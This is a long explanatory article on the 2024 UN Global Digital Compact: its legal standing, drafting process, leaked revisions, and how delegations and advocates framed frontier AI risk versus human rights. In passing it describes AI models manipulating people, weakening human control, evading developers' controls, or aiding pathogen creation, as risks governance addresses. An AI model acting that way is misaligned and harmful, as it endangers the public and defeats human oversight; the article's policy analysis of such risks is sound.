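# Frontier and Catastrophic AI Risk in the 2024 Global Digital Compact

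## What the Compact is and how its text was negotiated

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement among United Nations (UN) member states on digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). They adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a longer political declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data and AI. In it, governments also promised to create two UN bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a meeting of governments and other stakeholders.

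In the preamble of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments recognise that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". They also recognise the need to identify and reduce those risks and to keep technology under human oversight. The adopted text does not mention frontier models, loss of human control or AI catastrophe. It is hard to establish who shaped this wording, because the drafts do not name any delegation and the last months of negotiations were private.

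### Legal standing and structure

The Compact is Annex I to General Assembly resolution 79/1, a text that states do not ratify and courts do not enforce. A news report reposted by the Plawiuk blog (2024) on the day of adoption described the Pact and its annexes as non-binding and noted that this raised concerns about implementation.

Its clauses still differ in practical effect. Pledges about national conduct, such as the one to refrain from internet shutdowns, depend on each government's goodwill, while requests to the UN's own officers start a process. Surasky (2024), an analyst who blogged about the talks, summarised one such request in the late-August draft. It has the President of the General Assembly appoint diplomats to work out terms of reference for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and submit them to the Assembly for approval. That clause could produce institutions even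 if every government ignored the rest of the Compact.

The Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, according to the UN's meeting coverage, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*. Russia had first proposed an amendment about non-interference in domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion carried by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. In UN practice, adoption without a vote counts as consensus, which is weaker than unanimity because a state can disown a text without blocking its adoption, as Russia did. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Russia's representative, Vershinin, distancing the country from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact.

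The Pact contains 56 pledged actions, on subjects from development finance to Security Council reform, and has a second annex, the Declaration on Future Generations. *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists a pair of chairs for each text: Germany and Namibia for the Pact, Sweden and Zambia for the Compact, and Jamaica and the Netherlands for the Declaration. In September 2024, a US State Department official wrote in *Latest on GDC*, a mailing-list thread started by Alexander (2024), that talk in New York was almost entirely about the Pact and that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact.

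The Compact sets out five objectives:

1. to close digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030;
2. to widen inclusion in the digital economy and its benefits;
3. to foster a safe and open digital space that respects human rights;
4. to advance responsible and compatible approaches to data governance;
5. to enhance the international governance of AI for humanity's benefit.

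Thirteen principles precede the commitments, most of which are tagged with one or more of the Sustainable Development Goals. Much of the detail concerns development. For example, governments commit to finding ways to finance internet connections for the 2.6 billion people who have none, and to connecting all schools and hospitals. The fifth objective is devoted to AI. AI also appears in the first objective, which treats open AI models as public goods worth funding, and in a principle that covers the whole life of a technology from design to decommissioning. The preamble limits the entire Compact to "the non-military domain".

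### The co-facilitators and the silence procedure

In October 2022, the President of the General Assembly chose Rwanda and Sweden to facilitate the process, and on 10 October 2023 chose Sweden and Zambia, according to the UN's *Global Digital Compact* page. Ambassadors Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, the co-facilitators, chaired the talks, gathered comments and wrote each draft. Their first full text, the 13-page zero draft, drew on a February 2024 outline and the comments that followed it (IISD, 2024). The process then alternated between formal readings by delegations and revisions by the co-facilitators. In a letter of 3 June, Eneström and Milambo (2024) still hoped for consensus before the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on the Sustainable Development Goals. Agreement was not close when the next draft came out on 26 June, the date given in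 Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024).

In July the co-facilitators used the silence procedure, in which the chair circulates a text that counts as agreed unless a delegation objects, or "breaks silence", before a deadline. According to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024), the window is 72 hours and any objection sends the text back to consultations. *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024), from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, gives the deadline for the third revision as 3 p.m. in New York on 16 July. The text was circulated on 12 July, so the period for objections included a weekend.

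The procedure favours the current draft. A delegation with a mild complaint has to weigh it against the risk of looking obstructive, and silence may mean support, indifference or fatigue. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by the DNS Research Federation (DNSRF), a research group on internet policy, says that only the contested passages reopen for negotiation. A clause that nobody challenges in the first round therefore becomes harder to improve later, even for governments that would have liked something stronger.

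Delegations objected to the third revision under the silence procedure, and to the fourth in late August. The co-facilitators then passed a barely altered text to the President of the General Assembly. The Pact for the Future went through a separate final round, in which Yang (2024), the Assembly's new President, circulated a revised draft with a deadline of 16 September for objections.

### Which drafts the public could see

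Outsiders could follow the talks easily until the end of June. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* web page has the zero draft and the first three revisions, but the third was posted there late. That revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), is dated 11 July. The co-facilitators sent it out on 12 July, and it appeared the same day on an ICANN mailing list, in a thread titled *GDC Rev 3_silence procedure.pdf* (2024). Two weeks later, Markovski (2024), in *GDC updates*, told the same list that the UN site still did not have it. *On why the UN Global Digital Compact is a Trojan horse* (2024), a blog post from about a week before the August consultations, reported that the UN had "finally" made it public.

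The UN's page does not include the fourth revision. Alexander (2024) shared a copy on the ICANN list on 28 August, after several people had passed it on, and DNSRF called that copy unofficial. The text of 6 September reached the list within days. The wording of these later copies is reasonably trustworthy, because people with different interests compared them paragraph by paragraph and their descriptions agree.

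| Date on the text | Draft | What happened to it | How the public got it | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | Zero draft | Presented on 5 April; first reading in April and May | Official publication | IISD |
| 15 May | Rev 1 | Presented on 16 May; second reading set for 6 and 7 June | Official publication | Eneström and Milambo |
| 26 June | Rev 2 | Further consultations in early July | Official publication | Digital Watch |
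| 11 July | Rev 3 | Under silence from 12 to 16 July; delegations broke silence | Leak on 12 July; official publication later, apparently in August | ICANN |
| 27 August | Rev 4 | Under silence until 29 August; delegations broke silence | Leak by 28 August; not on the UN's page of drafts | Alexander |
| 6 September | Final revised text | Sent to the President of the General Assembly with a letter of 9 September | Mailing list by 10 September | Alexander |
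| 22 September | Adopted text | Adopted without a vote | Official publication | United Nations |

When the process closed in July, it shut out the press and also the companies, campaigners and engineers who had commented on earlier drafts. DNSRF noted that these groups could not see which passages were in dispute until the August leak. The UN did hold an open session for them on 22 August, five days before the next draft.

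### Two vocabularies for harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm from AI, for instance if someone uses a model to cause mass casualties or people lose control of a system.

Human-rights language is treaty-style wording that ties a commitment to international human rights law and to harms that rights-holders suffer. The *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), which about three dozen organisations and individuals endorsed that July, objected that a paragraph on surveillance referred only to "international law". That phrase alone leaves governments more discretion over surveillance. The signatories wanted the paragraph to name human rights law because it requires targeted surveillance to be lawful, legitimate, necessary and proportionate.

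A risk-based approach sets the strictness of measures by the likelihood and severity of harm. The phrase was in use well before the zero draft. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running guide to the process, reports that the issues paper Rwanda and Sweden released in September 2023 called for risk-based approaches to AI. The approach does not by itself specify which harms count, so a government can apply it to biased hiring software without mentioning frontier models.

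Suppose an AI system helps someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. An official who thinks in terms of risk will ask how much the system adds to what that person could have managed alone, how likely the attempt is to succeed and how many people could die. The official will then look for remedies that apply to the model and its developer, such as tests before release, blocks on certain requests or perhaps no release at all. Even a low probability can justify strict rules because the possible death toll is so high, and the rules can take effect before anyone falls ill.

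In human-rights language, those at risk have rights to life and health, the state has a duty to protect them, and the company has a responsibility to look for such harms and offer remedy. This language also raises questions that an estimate of total deaths can hide, such as which communities would get medicine last, or whether reading everyone's conversations with the system as a safeguard is itself an abuse. It is less helpful for addressing scale. A right to remedy does little for the victims of a pandemic, and a clause that treats every violation alike gives no reason to look first at the few models that could contribute to a pandemic.

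Rights wording and risk wording overlap. The human rights due diligence that the Compact asks of technology companies involves looking for harms before they happen, and the civil society brief itself asked states and companies to stop using technologies that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". The Compact's preamble puts risk reduction, human oversight and the enjoyment of human rights in one sentence. A gain in rights wording between two drafts is therefore not evidence of a loss in risk wording, or the reverse. A pathogen from a state's military programme would fall outside the Compact whichever wording was used.

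### Evidence for who changed the text

Because the co-facilitators wrote every draft, the drafts don't show who proposed a new phrase. According to IISD (2024), the co-facilitators' letter of 15 May credited the first revision only in general terms, to input from member states and observers. Tracing a phrase to its source therefore depends on other material, which varies widely in quality.

A delegation's recorded request is strong evidence of what it wanted. When the General Assembly debated the Pact and its annexes in October 2024, Pakistan, speaking for a group of like-minded states, regretted that the Pact did not mention sovereign equality or non-interference. The group's position is clear from the UN's coverage of the debate, *General Assembly Adopts Political Declaration on Antimicrobial Resistance*, even though the UN labels such coverage as not an official record. There is a good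 case that a request caused a change when it came before the draft and the new wording follows it closely, but the case is weaker when several delegations had asked for similar things.

Press and observer accounts carry less weight. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024) lists the European Union, the G77 (the main bloc of developing countries), the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among those that broke silence on the third revision. For the fourth, it names Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India, and lists more than 20 disputed paragraphs, including those on the Scientific Panel. It does not match countries to paragraphs, so it does not show that India, for example, opposed the Panel. Observer accounts can also be unclear about public events. The IISD (2024) summit report gives the impression that the 143 votes were on Russia's amendment,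 but the Assembly was voting on the motion to set it aside.

Between the fourth revision and the text of 6 September, the co-facilitators cut a clause requiring that restrictions on internet access comply with international law. Surasky (2024), in *Global Digital Compact*, quotes the deleted words but does not name a delegation behind the cut. The deletion alone does not show who wanted it, because either a government known for shutting down the internet or a state that found the clause too permissive could have wanted it removed.

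## What governments and advocates asked for before drafting began, 2021 to March 2024

In September 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation, in which he suggested that governments agree on a Global Digital Compact at a Summit of the Future. His list of possible subjects included AI regulation, but most of it concerned internet access, personal data and rights online. By the time he explained the idea in detail, ChatGPT had been public for about five months and AI had become much more central to the proposal.

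### The Secretary-General's policy brief

Guterres set out his plan in the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), dated 25 April. He named AI as one of three areas where countries urgently needed to cooperate. He argued that companies were racing to sell AI before its outputs were reliable or explainable and before anyone had fully assessed the consequences, while laws failed to keep up. He wrote that it was harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. He expected AI to cause trouble in schools, the job market and public debate, and he feared that states would use it for surveillance, court cases and war without proper safeguards.

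Guterres's diagnosis of AI does not use the words "catastrophic" or "existential". His closest wording was a warning about "global harms that we cannot mitigate". That sentence also mentions escalation and directly follows one about autonomous weapons, so he may have been thinking mainly of military dangers. He also observed that groups had already written more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, many of which agreed that people should oversee AI systems and be able to shut them down. Shutdown bears directly on loss of control, though Guterres presented it as common ground and not as a new demand.

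Altukhova, of the SDG Lab, a UN office in Geneva, summarised two of the UN chief's proposals. One was a joint research effort with industry to keep the design and use of AI in line with human values, with guidelines for each sector. The other was a high-level advisory body that would regularly review how countries govern AI. According to Macau Business' *UN chief proposes global digital compact to mitigate risks of digital technologies*, this body would recommend ways to align AI governance with human rights, the rule of law and the common good. It would therefore review rules and institutions rather than inspect AI models.

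Guterres launched an AI advisory body in October 2023, which he could do without the Compact. Its 39 members came from government, companies, civil society and universities and served in a personal capacity, according to SDG Knowledge Hub's *UN Secretary-General launches advisory board to support AI governance*. In an interim report of 21 December 2023, the members listed functions that international AI governance should perform, including regular scientific assessment, incident reporting and emergency coordination. They left the choice of institutions for their final report, due before the Summit of the Future.

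Human rights groups were at first preoccupied with the process. In *Food for thought* (2023), Global Partners Digital asked how non-governmental groups would take part and how the Compact would relate to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN's older process on digital policy. Advisers to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet, similarly objected in *FOC-AN Proactive Advice UN Global Digital Compact Process* (2023) that some themes did not match the areas already announced for the Compact.

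### Requests for provisions on advanced AI

The UN's technology envoy invited written submissions in early 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, sent one in March, the same month it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) does not propose a pause. The institute described the danger in terms familiar to the UN, as harm that could derail the Sustainable Development Goals. Its main complaint was that spending on AI safety research was tiny compared with spending on new products.

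The institute also organised a consultation of 41 people from 25 organisations, including the AI company DeepMind, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Participants submitted 224 ideas in a survey, voted and commented on them, and then met for a final call. The Future of Life Institute published the results in April as *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023). The range of participants gives the document some weight, but the institute's staff sorted and condensed the answers, and people could respond anonymously, so an individual proposal does not necessarily have the support of all 25 organisations.

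The submission closest to the later debate on frontier AI came from a think tank in Geneva. In the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, the authors concentrated on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Their reasoning ran as follows:

1. Developers do not design these models in detail. They "grow" them, and the models gain new abilities as developers add computing power.
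2. Nobody can predict which abilities will appear, and even the engineers do not know how a model reaches its conclusions.
3. Developers therefore cannot reliably make the models act in line with human values, a difficulty known as the alignment problem.
4. If developers keep making the models larger, AI could weaken human control over critical infrastructure and manipulate people.

The Simon Institute argued that bias and privacy violations had the same causes as these larger dangers: developers were not accountable, and researchers lacked tools for understanding what happens inside a model. It said better tools and outside audits would help with all of these problems. This argument gave diplomats concerned mainly with discrimination a reason to support measures that also addressed loss of control.

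Together, the three documents contain requests specific enough to compare with the later drafts:

| Request | Who asked for it |
|---|---|
| A UN panel of AI experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Future of Life Institute; its consultation |
| A UN forum where every country can discuss any AI issue, with no topics excluded | Future of Life Institute |
| More money for AI safety research, spread across world regions | Future of Life Institute |
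| Reliable tools for interpreting how models work | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance |
| Risk management at every stage, from design to use | Future of Life Institute; its consultation |
| Outside inspection of cutting-edge systems before release | The consultation |
| International coordination of independent AI auditors | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance |
| A database of AI accidents | The consultation |
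| Common standards for reporting AI incidents | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance |
| Whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced AI | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance |
| Compatible safety standards across countries | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance |
| Consideration of a ban on non-human control of nuclear launches | The consultation |

The overlap between the documents is less impressive than it looks, because the Simon Institute was one of the 25 organisations in the consultation. The Future of Life Institute also suggested that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could follow if the expert panel succeeded, but it did not ask the Compact to create one.

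### The United States submission and the Bletchley Declaration

In its written contribution, the United States also asked for the Compact to take a "risk-based approach" to AI, like the one in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It listed risks to jobs, human rights, safety, privacy and national security, and said the ultimate impact of advanced technologies was uncertain.

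In a risk-based approach, the danger of a system depends on the setting in which people design, develop and use it. The same software might need strict controls in a hospital and few in a video game. The Simon Institute was worried about a case that fits this approach less easily, a general-purpose model whose abilities are unknown before anyone has chosen a use for it. The approach can cover such a model only if the assessment begins with the model rather than its application.

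The United States asked for risk management and an approach to trustworthy AI based on both human rights and safety. It also wanted to preserve economic incentives to innovate and allow for different national rules. It warned against duplicating existing UN work and wanted discussion of the Compact to continue at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to governments, companies and civil society. These proposals left little room for the new UN bodies on the Future of Life Institute's list.

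In November 2023, at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) endorsed much stronger language about AI in the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, whether deliberate or unintentional. Their definition of frontier AI included some narrower systems that could cause similar harm. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and recognised that people might have trouble controlling frontier models and keeping them aligned with human intentions.

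The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, so language about catastrophic risk was evidently acceptable to some countries outside the rich West. Diplomats in New York could cite the Declaration as a precedent, but not as the agreed position of the UN membership, because the United Kingdom had chosen which countries to invite and about 165 of the UN's 193 members had no part in the text.

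### The consultations of February 2024

The co-facilitators began hearing from governments on 12 February 2024. Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024) records the consultations in machine-made summaries, which indicate each country's position but not its exact words. Brazil supported an international scientific body or forum that would build consensus on digital technologies, including AI, and recommend ways to manage their effects. Colombia wanted risk assessments, audits and oversight. India asked the Compact to address misuse of AI by non-state groups. The EU supported an advisory service on technology at the UN's human rights office and presented its own AI Act as an example of balanced regulation.

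The Holy See, a UN observer, came closest to the language of existential risk. According to the summary, its delegate said digital technologies in general could threaten "our existence and environment" but could also greatly improve human life if people used them responsibly. On AI specifically, the Holy See asked for data protection and respect for human dignity.

On 23 February the co-facilitators circulated an outline of the Compact. One of its four areas for commitments was "Governing emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity", as quoted in the Disruptive Competition Project's *Maximizing the Impact of the UN’s Proposed Global Digital Compact*. The outline proposed contents for the other three areas but left the AI chapter as a placeholder. When delegations met again on 29 February, Eneström explained that its contents were pending "ongoing UN discussions",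 according to Digital Watch's automatic transcript. The main discussion at the time was about an AI resolution the United States was preparing for the General Assembly.

Several developing countries disliked this arrangement. Egypt had warned on 12 February that separate AI talks in New York should not settle the Compact's content in advance. Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, repeated the point on 29 February. It called the resolutions on AI "preliminary attempts" and hoped to use the advisory body's final report as well. The group asked for equal participation by all countries, a leading role for the UN, and help with skills and technology. Uganda did not ask for safety measures in its remarks on AI.

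Costa Rica, which also spoke for the Dominican Republic, made the strongest request on advanced AI. Its delegate wanted the Compact to go further than the resolution in two ways:

- **Models.** Governments should distinguish AI models from their applications, and safe, well-tested models from uncertain ones that lack guardrails and oversight. Countries could then share the safe ones widely.
- **Research and development.** The UN had never dealt with the stage at which companies and universities create cutting-edge technology. No international framework existed to decide "whether and how to develop advanced technologies" or how to distribute the benefits. The Compact could fill this gap.

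This request was unusual because the word "whether" implied that governments might decide together not to build something. Costa Rica linked that power to a fair share of the benefits, which gave developing countries their own reason to support it. Costa Rica also endorsed the human rights advisory service that the EU had backed.

Russia opposed creating supranational bodies to regulate AI. Its delegate said that AI was simply a kind of information and communications technology and that experts were calling it "emerging" to justify such bodies. In Russia's view, they would help the leading technology countries protect their advantage. Russia wanted fair technical standards, secure data and a Compact made up only of recommendations.

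The other delegations that spoke about AI had narrower requests:

| Delegation | Main emphasis | What it asked for on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small States Group (Singapore speaking) | Development and risk | A wider chapter covering the development and use of AI, including open-source AI, as well as its risks |
| EU | Human rights | Revisions to the outline on AI, and a role for companies and civil society in governing it |
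| Australia, Canada and New Zealand | Human rights | Governance of AI that respects human rights and includes the countries most exposed to its risks |
| Kenya | Safety and human rights | Safe AI that protects human rights, with the UN in the primary role |
| Baltic states (Latvia speaking) | Human oversight | Transparency and human control over decisions |
| Bangladesh | Safety | Safe, secure, trustworthy and explainable AI, to prevent bias and unintended effects |
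| Lesotho | Safety | Language promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| Japan | Safety | Provisions that build on the Hiroshima AI process, an initiative of the G7 group of rich democracies |
| China | Development | Equal rights for all countries, help for developing ones, and no use of AI to interfere in other states |
| El Salvador | New governance | A coordinated mechanism for governing AI, with a key role for the UN |
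| Republic of Korea | Freedom and development | AI that expands human freedom, and adoption of the draft resolution |
| United Arab Emirates | Innovation | Governance of AI applications alongside support for open-source AI |
| Iran | Transparency | Information about the algorithms that digital platforms use |
| Mexico | Transparency | Explainable systems, so that people can find errors and discrimination |

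Most of the requests for safety were brief. Bangladesh, Lesotho and Japan used nearly the same adjectives, and none said which systems to test or who should test them. Romania referred to "frontier technologies, including AI", but UN diplomats use "frontier technologies" for new technology of every kind, so the phrase does not show interest in frontier models. Brazil returned to its idea of shared scientific work and now spoke of evidence on the risks of rapid digital change, with disinformation and jobs as examples.

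The transcript does not contain the word "Bletchley", even though more than a dozen of the governments that spoke had signed the Declaration four months earlier. Neither the United Kingdom, which had hosted the summit, nor the United States mentioned AI. Nigeria's microphone appears to have cut out just as its delegate turned to the subject. These omissions are weak evidence of indifference, because national statements were limited to three minutes, the meeting was about the structure of the document, and the co-facilitators had also invited written comments by 8 March. The United States was also already pursuing its main aims on AI through the resolution.

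The United States did use its time to oppose a new institution, the Digital Cooperation Forum, which Guterres had proposed as an annual meeting to review progress on the Compact. Only Bangladesh spoke in favor of the forum, according to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024). The same summary lists 16 countries and groups that wanted to build on existing institutions or avoid duplication, including the G77 and China, the EU, India, Russia and the United Kingdom. Their remarks were about following up the whole Compact, so not all of them necessarily opposed a scientific panel on AI. Of the delegations that spoke that day, only Russia objected specifically to new bodies for AI.

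### Resolution 78/265

The General Assembly adopted the United States' resolution on 21 March 2024 without a vote. More than 120 other countries had co-sponsored or backed it, Mishra reported for the UN's news service in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). They included China, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The resolution is not binding, but unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it gave the co-facilitators AI language that every government had allowed to pass.

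The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) centres on the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which had already appeared in the title of an executive order President Biden issued in October 2023. That order required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the US government. The General Assembly gave the phrase a broader and softer meaning. It covers AI systems "in the non-military domain" that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. A government could meet most of this description without assessing what a model can do.

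In the preamble, governments recognised that badly designed or malicious AI could slow development, widen digital divides, reinforce discrimination, distort information and weaken human rights. At the end of the list, they added a greater risk of accidents and of threats from malicious actors. Those threats could include an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen, but the list does not indicate the scale of such an attack or mention a loss of human control.

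The measures are more useful for frontier AI than the list of risks. Governments encouraged one another to:

- identify, test for and reduce risks during design and development, before anyone uses a system;
- let users and outside groups report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents after testing and release;
- invest in safeguards, including physical security and the security of AI systems;
- share information on managing risks across the life of AI systems, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems".

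The resolution covers testing before release and incident reporting, both on the advocates' list from 2023, but its verbs are weak and the sharing of information depends on "mutually agreed terms". Its definition does not say what makes a system "advanced". The firmest wording is in a paragraph on human rights, which calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". Civil society groups used the same phrase in their joint brief on the Compact that July.

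When the United States introduced the text, its ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges". In the remarks quoted by SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*, her example was deepfakes that could damage political debate. "Existential" here referred to a threat to democratic politics, so the speech is not evidence of American support for action on human extinction.

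The limit to non-military uses excluded several earlier requests. Guterres had written about autonomous weapons in his policy brief, the Future of Life Institute had wanted a forum with no forbidden subjects, and its consultation had raised the control of nuclear launches. The limit is also hard to apply to the most capable models, because an army and a hospital can use the same general-purpose model, and a serious flaw in it would affect both. The definition refers to AI systems in a domain and does not explain how to treat a model used in two.

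Once the Assembly adopted the resolution, the co-facilitators no longer had a reason to leave the AI chapter empty. Their zero draft, dated eleven days later on 1 April, included a chapter on AI.

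## The zero draft of April 2024 and the first reactions

Milambo and Eneström (2024) sent governments the zero draft on 1 April. Its AI chapter, paragraphs 43 to 51, draws on comments from the consultations and on the work of the Secretary-General's AI advisory body, which Milambo named as a source when presenting the draft on 5 April. The advisory body had briefed governments on its ideas on 25 March. It proposed a scientific panel that would report every six months and give early warning of risks, an annual high-level meeting on AI governance, and a global fund, according to Lynch (2024) in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, an article for the development news site Devex. The zero draft contains versions of all three. The panel clause probably came from the advisory body, because the six-month interval is distinctive.

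The co-facilitators set a target of $100 million for the fund, whereas the advisory body had wanted $10 billion to start it. The co-facilitators did not propose an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that Guterres had raised in 2023 and that the advisory body considered premature.

### Provisions on risk

Paragraph 43 of the zero draft opens with the sentence closest to the language of catastrophic risk. Governments would have recognised that emerging technologies were creating opportunities but also "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown". The sentence covers emerging technologies in general and does not oblige anyone to act. "Risks for humanity" could mean threats to human survival or simply harm to people. The sentence mattered mainly as a justification for the rest of the chapter, because a government that accepts that some dangers are unknown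 will find it harder to argue against looking for them. The preamble of the adopted Compact contains a slightly altered version.

In paragraph 46, governments would have agreed that international governance of AI "should" promote scientific consensus and help to harmonise norms, safety standards and risk management. The paragraph does not specify how strict the harmonised rules should be. Suppose one country makes developers test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and another accepts the developer's word. They could harmonise their rules by both requiring the test or by both accepting the developer's word. The matching action, in paragraph 49(c), is a non-binding call for standard-setting organisations to work together on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, environmental sustainability, gender equality and human rights.

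Paragraph 49(a) is firmer and would have committed governments to establish an International Scientific Panel on AI "under the auspices of the UN" to assess risks and opportunities independently. The President of the General Assembly would have appointed diplomats to draft the panel's terms of reference, which the Assembly would have had to adopt. The panel would then have had to publish every six months, a demanding schedule for a scientific body. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the model many advocates had in mind, takes several years to complete a full assessment.

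The panel would have drawn on national and regional "horizon-scanning", the work governments and regional bodies do to spot new developments. It would have depended on what they chose to share, and the clause gave it no right to information from companies. If a government laboratory found during private tests that an unreleased model could evade its developer's controls, the panel would have learned of it only if that government or the developer passed the finding on.

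The panel would also have provided early warning "as necessary". The co-facilitators left open how serious a danger had to be before the panel issued a warning, whom it should warn and whether anyone had to respond. This was still the provision best suited to frontier AI, because the panel could have warned of a new ability before it caused harm.

Paragraph 49(b) would have created an annual dialogue on AI governance. Participants would have included experts from companies, universities, civil society and "government AI safety institutes or other equivalent offices". AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced models. The United Kingdom, the United States and Japan had set them up by April 2024, but most UN members had nothing similar, so many governments would have sent officials from a digital ministry or a regulator.

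The dialogue's three tasks were to make countries' safety and risk management frameworks more compatible, to share good practice, and to promote safety standards that governments had developed through the AI safety summits. The last task would have extended the summits' work to the many UN members that had no part in the Bletchley Declaration. But the dialogue would at first have had few such standards to promote, because Bletchley had produced a political declaration rather than technical standards, and the second summit, in Seoul, was still a month away.

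The zero draft excluded military uses only in the summit clause, which was limited to "non-military AI safety". The preamble did not yet confine the whole Compact to the non-military domain, and paragraph 49(a) would not have stopped the panel from studying military AI.

The zero draft left out much of what advocates had requested in 2023. It did not provide for outside inspection of models before release, a database of AI accidents or protection for whistleblowers. The fund would have paid for data sets, computing capacity, training in AI skills and AI projects for the Sustainable Development Goals, but not for safety research, which had been the subject of the Future of Life Institute's main complaint. The draft did not mention frontier models, catastrophe or loss of control, and it lacked the reference to human oversight that appears in the adopted preamble.

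### Provisions on human rights

Principle 7(c) of the zero draft bases the Compact on international human rights law and requires governments to protect all human rights online as well as offline. This would have added little to the treaties most governments had already ratified. It was useful as a guide to interpreting the other clauses, since a government could hardly cite the Compact's AI chapter to defend a system that violated the principle.

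Paragraph 20 goes further, saying that governments "will apply" human rights law to the design, development, deployment, use and regulation of technology, so that "users" are safe from harm, bias and discrimination. Because this starts at the design stage, a government would have had to consider what a company does before it releases a model. But many of the people AI can hurt are not its users, such as someone the police misidentify with face recognition software, or the victim of a pathogen that a stranger designed with a chatbot.

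Under principle 7(g), governments would have promoted "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems that promote and protect human rights". The systems also had to support sustainable development and be reliable, explainable and inclusive. The wording closely follows resolution 78/265. Taken literally, the "explainable" requirement was hard to meet because, as the Simon Institute had pointed out a year earlier, even the engineers of large models do not know how those models reach their conclusions.

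Under paragraph 22, the Secretary-General would have submitted a proposal for a new UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service, which the General Assembly would have considered at its session beginning in September 2024. The service would have given governments, companies and others practical guidance, but only if they asked for it. For example, a ministry about to buy software for deciding welfare claims could have asked what safeguards the law required.

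Paragraph 43, which begins with unknown risks, ends with a commitment "to adhere to the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence". Members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had adopted this voluntary text in 2021. It recommends that governments assess the ethical impact of AI systems, and it rules out AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. "Adhere" is a strong verb for a voluntary document. A government that honoured the commitment would have had to check its own surveillance programmes against the text. The pledge would also have been new for the United States, which was outside UNESCO in 2021 and rejoined in 2023.

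The co-facilitators repeatedly put safety and rights in the same sentence. Principle 7(g) is one example, and paragraph 46 refers to safe, secure and trustworthy AI "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". The example with the most practical importance is paragraph 49(b)(ii), on the summits, under which the dialogue would have promoted "standards on non-military AI safety, trust and compatibility with international human rights law". Standards for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks and for checking whether it discriminates would have belonged on the same agenda. A delegation that objected to either part would have had to reopen the clause containing both.

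### The presentation of 5 April

Governments first reacted to the draft when the co-facilitators presented it in New York. The fullest record of the meeting is Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), a machine-generated transcript with some serious errors. In one passage, Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, appears to argue that proposals for new bodies "should already be discussed" if they fill gaps. The G77's written statement has "only" instead of "already", so the transcript makes a condition read somewhat like an endorsement.

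Other checks support the transcript. Its version of the EU's remarks on AI agrees with a written statement on the World Summit on the Information Society that the European Union (2024) made in Geneva on 17 April. Lynch quotes the American ambassador, Chris Lu, in nearly the same words as the transcript. For most other speakers, the transcript is a good guide to their general position, but it is too imprecise to support arguments that depend on a single word.

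The G77 and China called the AI proposals "a good basis" and wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. They also wanted more help with skills and technology, and attention to AI's effects on jobs. But because of the cost and the UN's shortage of cash, they would consider new bodies only where these filled gaps or strengthened existing arrangements. The bloc therefore supported the direction of the AI chapter but did not commit to the panel.

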